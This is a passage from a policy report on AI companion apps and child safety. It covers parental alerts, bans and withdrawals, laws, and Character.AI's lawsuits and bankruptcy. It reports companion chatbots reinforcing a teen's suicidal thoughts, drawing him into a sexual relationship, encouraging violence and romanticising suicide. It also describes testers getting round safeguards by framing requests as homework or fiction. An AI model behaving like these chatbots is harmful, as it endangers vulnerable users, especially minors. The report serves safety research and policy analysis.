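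*Safety Not Found*, a November 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Harm (called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until this year), describes a widely reported test of these alerts. The researchers set up four accounts registered to 13-year-olds in Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada, and linked each one to a parent's account. Brinsa reports that from 13 to 16 October they used each account to ask the same 30 questions, split evenly between eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm, and started a new conversation for every question.

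The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41%. For each of the other 71, they spent up to 20 minutes trying to get a harmful answer, often by presenting the request as homework, research or fiction. This raised the total to 98, or 82%. The 82% measures how often the safeguards failed against a persistent tester, and isn't an estimate of how often an ordinary teenager would get a harmful answer. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings, and objected that the researchers did not apply the method consistently across AI products.

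The Irish parent received two alerts and the British parent one, all about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received none, although the researchers checked for at least five days. No parent received an alert about eating disorders or substance abuse. The system may not be designed to flag substance abuse, but OpenAI had said in August that it was adding notifications about eating disorders.

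The group said that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). That is fair if each conversation counts as a case, since there were 40 opening conversations about suicide and self-harm alone and only three alerts. But a parent doesn't need an alert for every conversation to know that something is wrong, and two of the four parents received at least one. Four parents are too few to estimate how often alerts work, since two out of four is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. They are also too few to show that the system works better in Europe than in North America.

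The Youth AI Safety Institute ran larger tests and got no better results. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

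The institute suggests that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is. The October test casts some doubt on this. Its researchers waited at least a day after linking the accounts, yet the British and Irish alerts arrived within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. History may still make an alert more likely, but it doesn't seem essential. Human reviewers' decisions could also explain why similar conversations had different results.

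In a separate assessment, Common Sense Media found that alerts about suicide or self-harm often took more than 24 hours to arrive. An alert that late could still start a useful conversation, but it might not prevent an emergency.

Parents may also be too reassured when they get no alert. If the system alerts half of the parents whose children are in serious danger, and such danger is rare, getting no alert only halves the chance that a child is in danger. Providers should explain this when parents link their accounts to their children's, because parents who rely on the alerts may stop asking how their child is.

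Even with better detection, it would still be unclear how much parents should be told. Brinsa points out that teenagers need to be able to ask embarrassing questions in private, and may not ask them if a parent will find out. Some teenagers also have good reason to fear a parent's reaction. OpenAI lets either the parent or the teenager unlink their accounts at any time, so teenagers can end the arrangement, but a teenager in danger can also switch off the alerts.

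In July 2026, OpenAI extended its alerts for parents to cover violence. It now notifies parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar*, the Swedish version of its parental controls page. OpenAI does not intend these alerts to cover fiction, gaming or general anger, which is sensible because a fictional battle is no reason to alarm a parent. But the new alert is based on what the teenager has done, so parents would not learn from it that a character had frightened their child.

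## What happens when a provider bans users, characters or whole kinds of chat?

A ban ends the chat, unlike warnings, helpline numbers and parental alerts. Providers can ban an account, a character, a kind of conversation, or everyone in an age group or country. A wider ban reduces the need to judge individual messages, but more people lose something they wanted. On a companion app, they may lose a relationship as well as the content.

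### Banning an account

An account ban stops one person, who may then open another account. Character.AI and Chai told eSafety that they removed child sexual abuse material, self-harm material and pornographic images when users reported them, and banned the relevant account. It is unclear from the published answers whether that account belonged to the character's author or to the person chatting.

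Character.AI also banned or suspended users when it detected new child abuse material in a model's reply, but not when it detected references to such material in a user's own message. Most replies containing such material presumably followed a request. Still, users could be punished when their character had raised the subject, while users whose requests the model refused faced no penalty.

Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly tried to generate child abuse material. eSafety did not consider this appropriate for unlawful material, and that seems right, since the user could return a week later and try again.

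Suspending the user is also a poor answer to unsolicited content. If the sea captain threatens someone who was only talking about work, the cause is the model, the character card or a stored memory, which will all still be there when the user comes back. Other people who chat with the captain remain exposed in the meantime. The user loses a companion for a week because of something the companion wrote, and may not report the next threat. eSafety's findings describe no case of this kind, but one person interviewed by Eom and colleagues said a developer blocked users who asked good-faith questions about their companions' behaviour.

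Providers will sometimes ban the wrong person, because they can't always tell who steered a chat towards a harmful reply. Under a fair procedure, a reviewer would read the earlier conversation before any permanent ban. The provider would tell the user which rule they broke, let them appeal to a different reviewer, and let them read their old chats while they wait. eSafety says companies need human reviewers for appeals, but the four companies' published answers don't mention an appeal process. The interviewee who felt stigmatised by ChatGPT's safety system had filed a disability complaint with OpenAI and had heard nothing for over a month.

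### Removing a character

Removing a character protects everyone who might have chatted with it, so removal makes sense if the character's card tells the model to terrify people. But other users can write a similar card in minutes. Nolan reports that journalists found a Character.AI chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which had been used in more than 3,000 conversations and kept flirting with a reporter who claimed to be a child. The company removed it, but Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, still lists characters depicting Epstein among the site's inappropriate characters.

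A provider can also miss a dangerous character if it checks only the description. Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls finding characters that were described in their biographies as skilled in suicide prevention but romanticised suicide in role-play. Removing every openly cruel character would still leave the harmless-looking ones, which can respond just as badly in a crisis.

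Removing a character also affects people who used it without any trouble. On Character.AI, they lose access to their chat histories with it as well, according to Internet Matters. Losing a character can be serious for users. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company changed or ended its users' companions. They first grouped the cases by whether the service kept operating, but had to change this grouping because users described losing a single character or model much as others described a full shutdown. Some of these losses had nothing to do with users' safety, such as when Character.AI removed characters because of copyright claims.

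Chai used a milder measure. When its classifiers flagged a character as inappropriate for children, it removed the character from its public feed and default search. If the flag is wrong, fewer new people find the character, but those who already chat with it need not lose it. But hiding a character protects only people who would have found it by browsing. If one line of the character's card causes the problem, the provider could instead remove that line, tell the author why, and let the author contest the decision.

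### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

The best-studied ban on a kind of conversation is Replika's removal of erotic role-play. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. Replika had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, as De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) recount in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. Companions that had previously joined in now answered erotic messages with "let's change the subject".

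Replika gave no warning before it introduced its filters. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said on 12 February that they were "here to stay", in a statement quoted by the blogger giovanh (2023).

Replika's ban on erotic role-play applied equally to children and to adults who had paid for the feature. About half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Some users without a subscription, who had never had erotic role-play, also said their companion's personality had changed.

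De Freitas and colleagues compared 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit before and after 3 February, using software to classify their tone.

| January and February 2023 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

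The share of negative posts rose from about 25% to 38%. There was no such rise in the same period of 2022 or after an ordinary Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor routine complaints explain it. The date of the removal is less certain. The researchers use the day of the Italian order, but giovanh describes filters appearing in January. If so, the "before" figure already includes some of the anger, and the true rise was larger.

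The researchers also read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects, and found that 34 explicitly described such a struggle and 32 blamed it on changes to Replika. Forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. The removal evidently hurt some people badly, but forum posts can't show what share of users were affected.

On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, the company let people who had joined before 1 February go back to their original companion, with erotic role-play restored. Newer users did not get this option. Users did not need to appeal individually, but they could not have counted on public anger to reverse the decision.

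De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such an option helps by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those who read that their companion had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together had an average mourning score of 50.6 out of 100. The average was 39.0 among those who also read that they could return to the old version, so the option reduced mourning but did not remove it. When the companion had not changed, the same offer raised the average from 8.5 to 16.2, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

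The participants imagined a companion that had lost its warmth, not one that declined sexual scenes, so the experiment is better evidence about changes of personality than about filters. It suggests that a provider that bans one kind of scene should try to keep the rest of the companion the same. A companion can decline a scene kindly and in its own voice, which Replika's stock reply did not do.

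These studies measured how the removal harmed users, but not whether it reduced unwanted sexual messages or kept children away from sexual content. Without that evidence, nobody can say whether the global ban achieved more than better age checks and an adult-content switch would have.

### Leaving a country

Chub AI said it had blocked all adult-oriented companions for users in Australia from July 2025. On 1 October it blocked the whole service there. eSafety says Chub AI did this while the regulator was engaging with companies about protecting children. eSafety issued its formal notice on 16 October.

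A provider that blocks a whole country normally relies on users' IP addresses, which show roughly where a device is. A block on Australia would therefore shut out a tourist in Sydney, while an Australian could get around it with a VPN. Users can't usefully appeal, because the block doesn't depend on anything they did.

In eSafety's survey, 0.4% of children aged 10 to 17 had ever used Chub AI. That would be about 10,000 children nationally, but the estimate rests on around eight survey answers. When Chub AI left Australia, adults lost access too, however they used the app. Users elsewhere gained nothing, since Chub AI told eSafety that it had made no changes as a result of its own safety testing between July and September. Because the service had so few checks, leaving was probably better for Australian children than staying as it was, but making the app safer would have protected more people.

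### Character.AI's end of open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and said it would lower this limit over the following weeks. eSafety gives 25 November as the date in its guide to the app, but reports in its findings that the company ended chat for Australian minors in early 2026. The company introduced age checks in Australia around then, which may explain the difference.

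In its announcement, the company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025), a concern that a better violence filter would not have addressed. The change affected about two million of the app's 20 million users.

Minors could still read their old chats after Character AI stopped them from starting new ones, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. The company offered them videos and "Stories", which work like a choose-your-own-adventure book with generated pictures and voices. The campaign group ParentsTogether found that some Stories used cartoon characters to act out disturbing scenes. A story with set choices is much less likely to threaten a user by name or mention their street, but it can still be too frightening for a child.

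The ban also affected some adults. PiunikaWeb (2025) describes adults who were warned that they would lose chat access but could not find the option to verify their age, which was their way to appeal. A moderator referred them to a help page saying that the option was still rolling out and that people without it didn't need to do anything yet.

Many teenagers could get round the ban. ParentsTogether noted that Character.AI was checking existing children's accounts but not new adult ones. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) calls the app's age enforcement weak and reports anecdotal evidence that young people still get in. Teenagers who came back with a false age would get the adult version, so the ban most affected those who had given their real age.

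There are no good figures on where the two million went or how they fared. In eSafety's survey of early 2026, 4% of Australian children had used an AI companion in the past four weeks, so some children were still using them. The survey doesn't show whether any of them had moved from Character.AI to another app.

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, a study of Reddit posts about losing a companion, consider Character.AI's ban much needed but report that several users called it "absolute hell". In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), users objected that many teenagers went to these apps for comfort and creativity, not mainly for sex. One recommended sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material instead of a ban. Teenagers who were relieved, or who found something else to do, had less reason to post.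 Character.AI could have learned much more by asking a sample of departing users a month later how they were.

### Sudden or gradual?

If a provider believes that its product is harming children, it has reason to end their chats at once, because every extra day exposes them to more harm. Character.AI's restrictions for teenagers had already failed in testing, so the company couldn't assume that its filters would keep them safe while it phased out the chats. Teenagers may also become more attached during the delay.

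But losing a companion can itself be harmful. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* quotes Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at Berkeley, who welcomed the ban but warned that children "might feel like their best friend just died". She pointed out that abrupt loss has been associated with some suicidal behaviour. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said the time limits were better than stopping at once but argued for weaning users off more slowly. Adults have described similar losses. One of Eom and colleagues' interviewees said a change of model felt like their companion "being ripped out of my arms".

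Do and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. For 19 of their 30 cases, they analysed about seven million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used software to estimate how many expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and to score the intensity of grief language. They used three forums unrelated to AI companions as a comparison. Anxiety, stress, suicidal expression and the intensity of grief language rose immediately after the changes. Several of the effects were worse when users lost something their relationship depended on, or when the company gave them no practical help with the transition.

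This is good evidence that such changes upset communities, but weaker evidence of how they affect individuals. The software was trained on posts from forums such as r/depression and might wrongly classify a sad post about a deleted character as a sign of illness.

Neither the study nor the Replika research compares a sudden ending with a gradual one for teenagers. The choice depends on two unknown quantities. Let *h* be the daily risk of serious harm to a teenager who keeps chatting, *T* the length of the wind-down in days, and *d* the amount by which a gentler ending reduces the risk of serious harm from the loss. A wind-down is better if

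*h* × *T* < *d*

Character.AI's wind-down lasted 27 days. If each teenager's daily risk of serious harm were one in 100,000, a gradual ending would have to prevent more than 27 serious harms per 100,000 teenagers to be worthwhile. Shorter daily limits reduce the daily risk, so a few weeks of falling limits are easier to defend than several months of unrestricted chat.

A provider can also end some uses more slowly than others. It could stop new sign-ups and all graphic or sexual role-play on the first day, but let users end existing friendships with companions gradually, under its strictest filter. If a companion is encouraging a user to harm themselves, the provider should stop that chat immediately and put the user in touch with a person.

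### What a careful withdrawal includes

Safety or legal compliance was behind half of the 30 changes that Do and colleagues collected. It was also the reason for all five restrictions on what users could say or role-play, and none of the five came with adequate notice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no major companion platform that had designed a deliberate ending. A careful withdrawal would include:

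- **Notice.** The app should tell users what will change, when and why, before it happens. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which advance warning reduced feelings of loss, particularly among the most attached users. Notice alone isn't enough, though. The companion app Soulmate announced its closure about a week ahead, and users still held digital funerals.
- **A wind-down.** Daily limits should fall to zero by a fixed date, with an earlier stop for dangerous chats. Users could choose when to have their last conversation, since Poonsiriwong and colleagues found more sense of closure among people who had ended the relationship themselves. The companion should say goodbye without pleading.
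- **Access to old chats.** When the company behind the chatbot Pi turned to business customers, it gave users tools to export their conversations. An export can also help someone rebuild a companion elsewhere, as many Soulmate users tried to do. For a minor, who might rebuild it on an app with no filters, being able to read old chats may be safer than a full export.
- **Support.** Character.AI said it had consulted experts and offered teenagers lists of other forums and mental health resources. Torney wanted it to connect distressed teenagers with clinicians and to teach parents the signs of dependence.
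- **A working appeal.** Adults should be able to prove their age before the deadline, and should keep their chats until the provider has decided.
- **A clear answer about whether the change is final.** Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe users who believed a change was reversible and got caught in repeated attempts to fix their companion. A real option to go back can help, as the Replika experiment suggests, but a vague hope of one may prolong the distress.

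Companies need to plan these steps before they are in trouble. Knox and colleagues warn that short product cycles may leave them with no plan for shutting down a companion, and a company that has run out of money can't pay for much support. But some help costs little. Embodied, which made the children's robot Moxie, shut down after a funding round collapsed. It still gave advance notice and introduced OpenMoxie, a community project meant to keep the robot's basic functions working without the company.

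## What does the law require, and what have regulators and courts found?

The law requires few of the steps in a careful withdrawal. Lawmakers have concentrated on suicide, sexual content and making sure people know they are talking to a machine. Australia and China directly restrict violent output from companion apps, and Britain restricts it on some apps. The companion laws of California and New York don't mention it.

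### Where the law covers violence

| Jurisdiction | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Violent output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Codes in effect since 9 March 2026 | Keep age-restricted material from under-18s | High-impact violence, for minors only |
| United Kingdom | Children's duties in effect since July 2025 | Protect children on services where users share content | Serious violence, for minors only |
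| China | Rules in effect since 15 July 2026 | Control harmful content, dependence and crises | Restricted for all ages |
| European Union | AI Act applying in stages since February 2025 | Avoid harmful manipulation, disclose that the chatbot is AI | No specific rule |
| California | SB 243 in effect since 1 January 2026 | Respond to self-harm, limit sexual material for known minors | No rule |
| New York | In effect since 5 November 2025 | Respond to self-harm, remind users that the companion is not human | No rule |
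| United States (federal) | Bills only | No specific duty to test chatbots for child safety | Proposed |

Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes cover high-impact violence, as well as pornography and material about self-harm, suicide and disordered eating. According to eSafety, providers must use age assurance on their highest-risk features so that only adults can use functions that could generate such material. A medium-risk service does not need age checks if it has extra protections to stop children from generating this material. Providers must also assess their risks regularly, give users a clear way to report problems, and document their tests and improvements. eSafety can ask the Federal Court for penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach.

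"High-impact" is a term from Australia's classification scheme for films and games. A detailed torture scene would probably qualify, but the sea captain's remark that someone is standing outside the user's house probably wouldn't, because it describes no violence. The codes also don't protect adults from high-impact material, since it is lawful for them whether or not they asked for it.

Britain's Online Safety Act treats realistic depictions of serious violence as harmful to children, including graphic injuries to animals and fictional creatures. Its duties to protect children cover search services and services where users can encounter what other users share. A character app that publishes users' characters is therefore likely to be covered, but an app that gives each user a private companion may not be. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap for illegal content. Violent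 stories are usually legal, so that change alone would not protect children from them on private companion apps.

The EU has no rule specifically for AI companions. Its AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities such as their age, in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. This ban might cover a company that trained its companions to frighten lonely users into staying, but it almost certainly doesn't cover a single cruel message generated by accident. Since August 2026, providers have also had to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious.

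Data protection law has had more effect so far. In 2025, Italy's regulator fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million, following its 2023 order against the app. It found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data and adequate age checks. These findings carry more weight than a complaint because they followed an investigation, but they don't cover the content Replika generated. A provider could satisfy the regulator on both points and still send adults distressing scenes.

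China's rules on human-like AI services are the most extensive. A draft published by its internet regulator in December 2025 prohibited content that promotes violence or encourages suicide. It also prohibited verbal abuse and emotional manipulation that damage users' dignity or mental health, which is close to what this report calls relational harm. A person would have to take over the conversation if a user explicitly mentioned suicide, and providers would have to give notice before withdrawing a feature. The draft also prohibited content that endangers national security, a category that Chinese authorities interpret broadly, so the same rules could be used to stop companions from discussing politics.

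California's SB 243 is much narrower. An operator must have a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. A written sexual scene could fall outside this rule if it doesn't tell the minor to do anything. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

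New York requires companion apps to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. The apps must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm in users of any age, and must refer those users to help. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Neither state's law would have required the sea captain's provider to do anything about his threat.

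As introduced in Congress in October 2025, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, require age verification, and penalise companies whose chatbots encourage suicide, self-harm or imminent physical or sexual violence. The penalties would cover a companion that urges a teenager to attack someone, but not one that describes an attack on the teenager. On 30 November 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) that no federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harms to children or guard against those harms.

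### What eSafety learned about four companies

A provider may lack the means to carry out its legal duties. The answers that Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi gave to eSafety are the best public account of what measures such companies had in place. They cover July to September 2025, before the codes took effect, and relate to a different set of rules, the Basic Online Safety Expectations. eSafety did not verify the answers, so they describe only what the companies said they did. They are not findings that anyone broke the codes.

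Leaving out the models that eSafety considered irrelevant, such as those that only produce speech, the published percentages give the following picture.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | All models in use | All models in use | Some models | Some models |
| Models with checks on users' messages | 100% | About 50%, plus 17% that a partner checked | 56% for child abuse material, none for self-harm or pornography | 67% for child abuse material, 50% for self-harm and pornography |
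| Models with checks on replies | 100% | About 67% | None | 50% for child abuse material |

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Character.AI and Chai said they retrained their classifiers when these tests exposed a failure. Nomi said it had held back models that failed its self-harm checks and had tested its model with thousands of early users. None of the four used any of the formal AI safety frameworks that eSafety listed, though Character.AI said its work followed the same principles.

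Nomi, which had seven employees in total, said its staff spent time on safety but no one was dedicated to it. Chai's figure of 6.5 staff included engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on safety. eSafety accepts that small companies may lack the money or skills to red-team every model, but their users face the same risks as a large company's.

The table omits Nomi's checks on replies for self-harm and pornography because eSafety reported them inconsistently. In its text, eSafety says Nomi lacked self-harm checks on 17% of its models and pornography checks on 33%. In its description of the accompanying chart, it gives 17% and 33% as the shares of models that had checks. Nomi therefore checked for self-harm on either 83% or 17% of its models, and nothing else eSafety published shows which figure is correct.

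Even accurate percentages could mislead, because they give the share of models checked, not the share of messages. A company that checks five of its six models could truthfully report 83% coverage, but if the sixth model writes 90% of its replies, only 10% of replies are checked. Nomi did not check users' messages for self-harm or pornography on its own proprietary model.

A larger gap is that eSafety did not ask about violence, so Character.AI's 100% figure doesn't show whether its filters would stop a torture scene. The codes now cover such scenes for minors, so any repeat of the exercise should include them.

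US companies must report child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house as soon as they find it. Character.AI told eSafety that it reported known material in users' prompts, but not newly created material. Neither Chai nor Nomi said that it reported any. eSafety noted these gaps but did not rule on whether the companies had broken US law.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In the United States, courts have had to apply older law on negligence, consumer protection and defective products. The first major case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at age 14.

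Nobody disputes that Sewell died or that he had used the app heavily, but the rest of the case consisted of allegations. The complaint claimed that an emotionally manipulative chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to the summary in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). A second lawsuit, from December 2024, alleged that the app had encouraged a teenager towards violence against his family.

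The companies asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss Garcia's claims. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects what its characters write, as it protects films and video games. In May 2025, Conway let most of the case continue. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. In her view, the companies had failed to explain why words that a language model strings together should count as speech.

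Conway left the question of whether chatbots have free speech for later in the case, when both sides would have had evidence to present. Her decision is often described as a ruling that they have none, which overstates it. At this point in a lawsuit, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the law would offer a remedy. Another court would also have been free to disagree with her.

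The part of the ruling about products may matter more for distressing content. Conway treated the app as a product, which makes its maker potentially liable for defects, but only where a claim concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, while a plot in which the captain drowns his crew is a matter of expression. A missing filter for unsolicited violence involves both, because the filter is a design feature that screens expression. A provider could argue that a court ordering it to install one is regulating stories. A user could reply that they never asked for the story and are complaining that the app doesn't follow their requests.

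No court answered this, because the parties settled. Sources date the settlement differently. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) puts it in 2025. The same reporter's later article, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026), says the company settled several such lawsuits in 2026 and links to a news report from 7 January. Jones says the case was "settled and dismissed" in October 2026. The last two dates are compatible if the parties announced an agreement in January and the court closed the case in October. A settlement isn't a finding that the app caused Sewell's death, and it sets no precedent on whether the app could have.

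### Kentucky's complaint

In 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to Chai, Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and larger AI companies. The Connecticut Attorney General says the letter demanded stronger safeguards and cited incidents of self-harm and violence. The letter has no legal force of its own, but it makes it harder for a company to claim later that it didn't know about the risk.

On 8 January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) lists violence among the things it alleges the app exposes minors to. It also alleges that characters encourage suicide and self-injury, make light of aggression, and offer mental health advice without any qualification. Kentucky calls the app a defective and unreasonably dangerous product and the company's conduct unfair and deceptive.

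The state's argument depends on what the founders knew. Both had worked on LaMDA, a conversational model. According to the complaint, Google chose not to release it at the time because of safety and ethical concerns. The complaint quotes Shazeer saying of the new app, "let's just like build this thing and launch as fast as we can". If a court accepted this account, the founders would find it difficult to argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm.

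The complaint bases its claims about violence partly on Common Sense Media's expert tests. These tests don't show how often teenagers in Kentucky received harmful replies, which a court might want to know before setting a penalty. Kentucky may have stronger evidence in the company's records.

State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves to Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats* lists the remedies the state seeks, including a court order to change the company's conduct, civil penalties and the surrender of profits. It also mentions an allegation that the company collected children's data without verifiable parental consent. That claim became more important in October, when the data went up for sale.

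### The bankruptcy and the states' demands

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Character Technologies cited high costs and potential liabilities from lawsuits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, meaning a buyer would get the app without the company's debts.

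Two days after the filing, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court what they expected of any buyer. As Bot Mutiny reports, they wanted:

- age assurance that doesn't rely only on a stated date of birth
- restrictions on open-ended chats for minors
- the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers
- safeguards for users in a crisis
- a privacy programme, and advertising opt-outs that work across devices
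- no training on chats beyond what users and parents had validly agreed to
- a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale
- an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human

None of these directly addresses violent scenes, although the states said their investigations had found possible violations, including minors' exposure to violent content. The states have not had to prove these suspicions. The states and the company tried to negotiate terms before the bankruptcy but failed to agree.

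In *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, Rijo (2026) found that the template sale contract for bidders left out all nine conditions that the states had set. A company called Smirks and Pangs then signed a contract to buy the app for $10 million. In *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, Rijo (2026) reports that this contract added promises about privacy consents, age checks and minors. Only the seller made these promises, and they all expired when the sale closed. The contract also required a court order moving users' chats without fresh consent and clearing the buyer of liability for earlier "user interactions".

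The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, was hard to identify. It was formed one day before Character.AI named it as a bidder, and the judge approved it only after the company revealed that its backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Shortly before the auction, Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. By then, 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of the data, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

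Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million, and Disney won a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology for $20 million. Character.ai said in its 2 December notice, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, that no accounts or associated data of users under 18 would go to Smirks and Pangs. If kept, that commitment would answer one of the states' main objections. The court has not yet approved either sale. It plans to hear arguments on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both sales around the end of the month.

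### What happens to the chats

Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories will move to the new owner with the app if the court approves. This benefits users, who could otherwise lose companions they had known for years. The company says the deal is not a sale of data to a data buyer, because Smirks and Pangs plans to run the app. But a new owner that runs the app can still use the chats in other ways unless a law, the contract or the court's order prevents it.

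Under American bankruptcy law, a company that promised customers not to transfer their personal information can normally break that promise in a sale only after an independent privacy expert, called a consumer privacy ombudsman, has advised the court. Whether Character.AI made this promise is disputed. Bot Mutiny says that the company's privacy policy allowed transfers, while Giella reports the states' view that the sale conflicts with the company's statements that it would not sell personal information. The court still ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, as Nguyen (2026) announced for Oregon's justice department in *Keeping Kids Safe*. An ombudsman can only advise, so users' protection depends on what the judge writes into the sale order.

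Leaving out minors' accounts will not remove all the children's chats. The company's records showed about 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, including just over 2.1 million with a declared age under 18. The states believe the company misclassified many other children as adults because for years it lacked adequate age checks. If as many children had given a false age as a true one, the sale would include another 2.1 million children's accounts. The company could reduce this number by running its newer age checks on old accounts, but that would mean analysing the same private chats again.

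Because Character.AI trains on users' chats, children's words may also have shaped the models, which are part of the sale. Jones points out that deleting a conversation doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it, and that personal information can sometimes be recovered from a trained model. He wants the sale paused until the court knows where the training data came from. According to the states, the company told its proposed buyer that it had records of the data's sources.

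The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has imposed a stronger remedy before. In 2022 it required the owners of Kurbo, a weight-loss app, to destroy models built with personal information collected from children under 13. It had earlier imposed a similar order on Everalbum, a photo app. Both companies agreed to these terms in settlements, whereas the claims against Character.AI are still unproven. Destroying its models would hurt adults who rely on their companions and leave less money for people with claims against the company. Retraining the models without children's chats would be milder, but expensive for a business that has just failed.

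Users could still export their chats or delete their accounts after the bankruptcy filing, according to Giella. The states warned that under the earlier terms, a buyer would not have to honour deletion requests. Users who don't want a new owner to have their chats are therefore safer deleting their accounts before the sale closes than asking the buyer to delete them afterwards.

### What happens to the safeguards

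Filters and age checks are easier to lose than data because they can disappear without anyone selling them. The states told the court that Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors is voluntary and that a purchaser could reverse it. Smirks and Pangs says it is committed to maintaining the company's safety standards. That may well be sincere, but users can't enforce a general commitment in a press notice.

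Statutory duties last longer. SB 243 will apply to Smirks and Pangs, as it did to the old company, if it offers AI companions to Californians, and the Australian codes will apply if it serves Australians. But a safeguard that no statute requires, such as a filter for unsolicited violence between adults, will remain only if the new owner chooses to keep it or the court makes it a condition of the sale.

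A licence like Disney's can give another company the technology without the age checks, moderators and complaint system that the original app had. Disney has strong reason to build its own safeguards because it has a reputation to protect, but the next company to license a failed provider's models may have less reason to do so.

People the app has already harmed are in the weakest position. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses private lawsuits, though a state can continue a case to enforce its own laws. If the court shields the buyer from claims over past chats, a user who had nightmares in 2025 could seek compensation only from what remains of the old company. The two winning bids total a little over $52 million, and everyone the company owes will have a claim on that money.

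### A general duty or a list of rules?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that companies should have a legal duty of care. This would require them to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harms to minors when designing and running a chatbot, test for such harms, and publish the results. The group argues that companies drop voluntary safeguards when they become inconvenient, and that they have a commercial reason to keep children talking. If one company is careful, teenagers may move to another that isn't.

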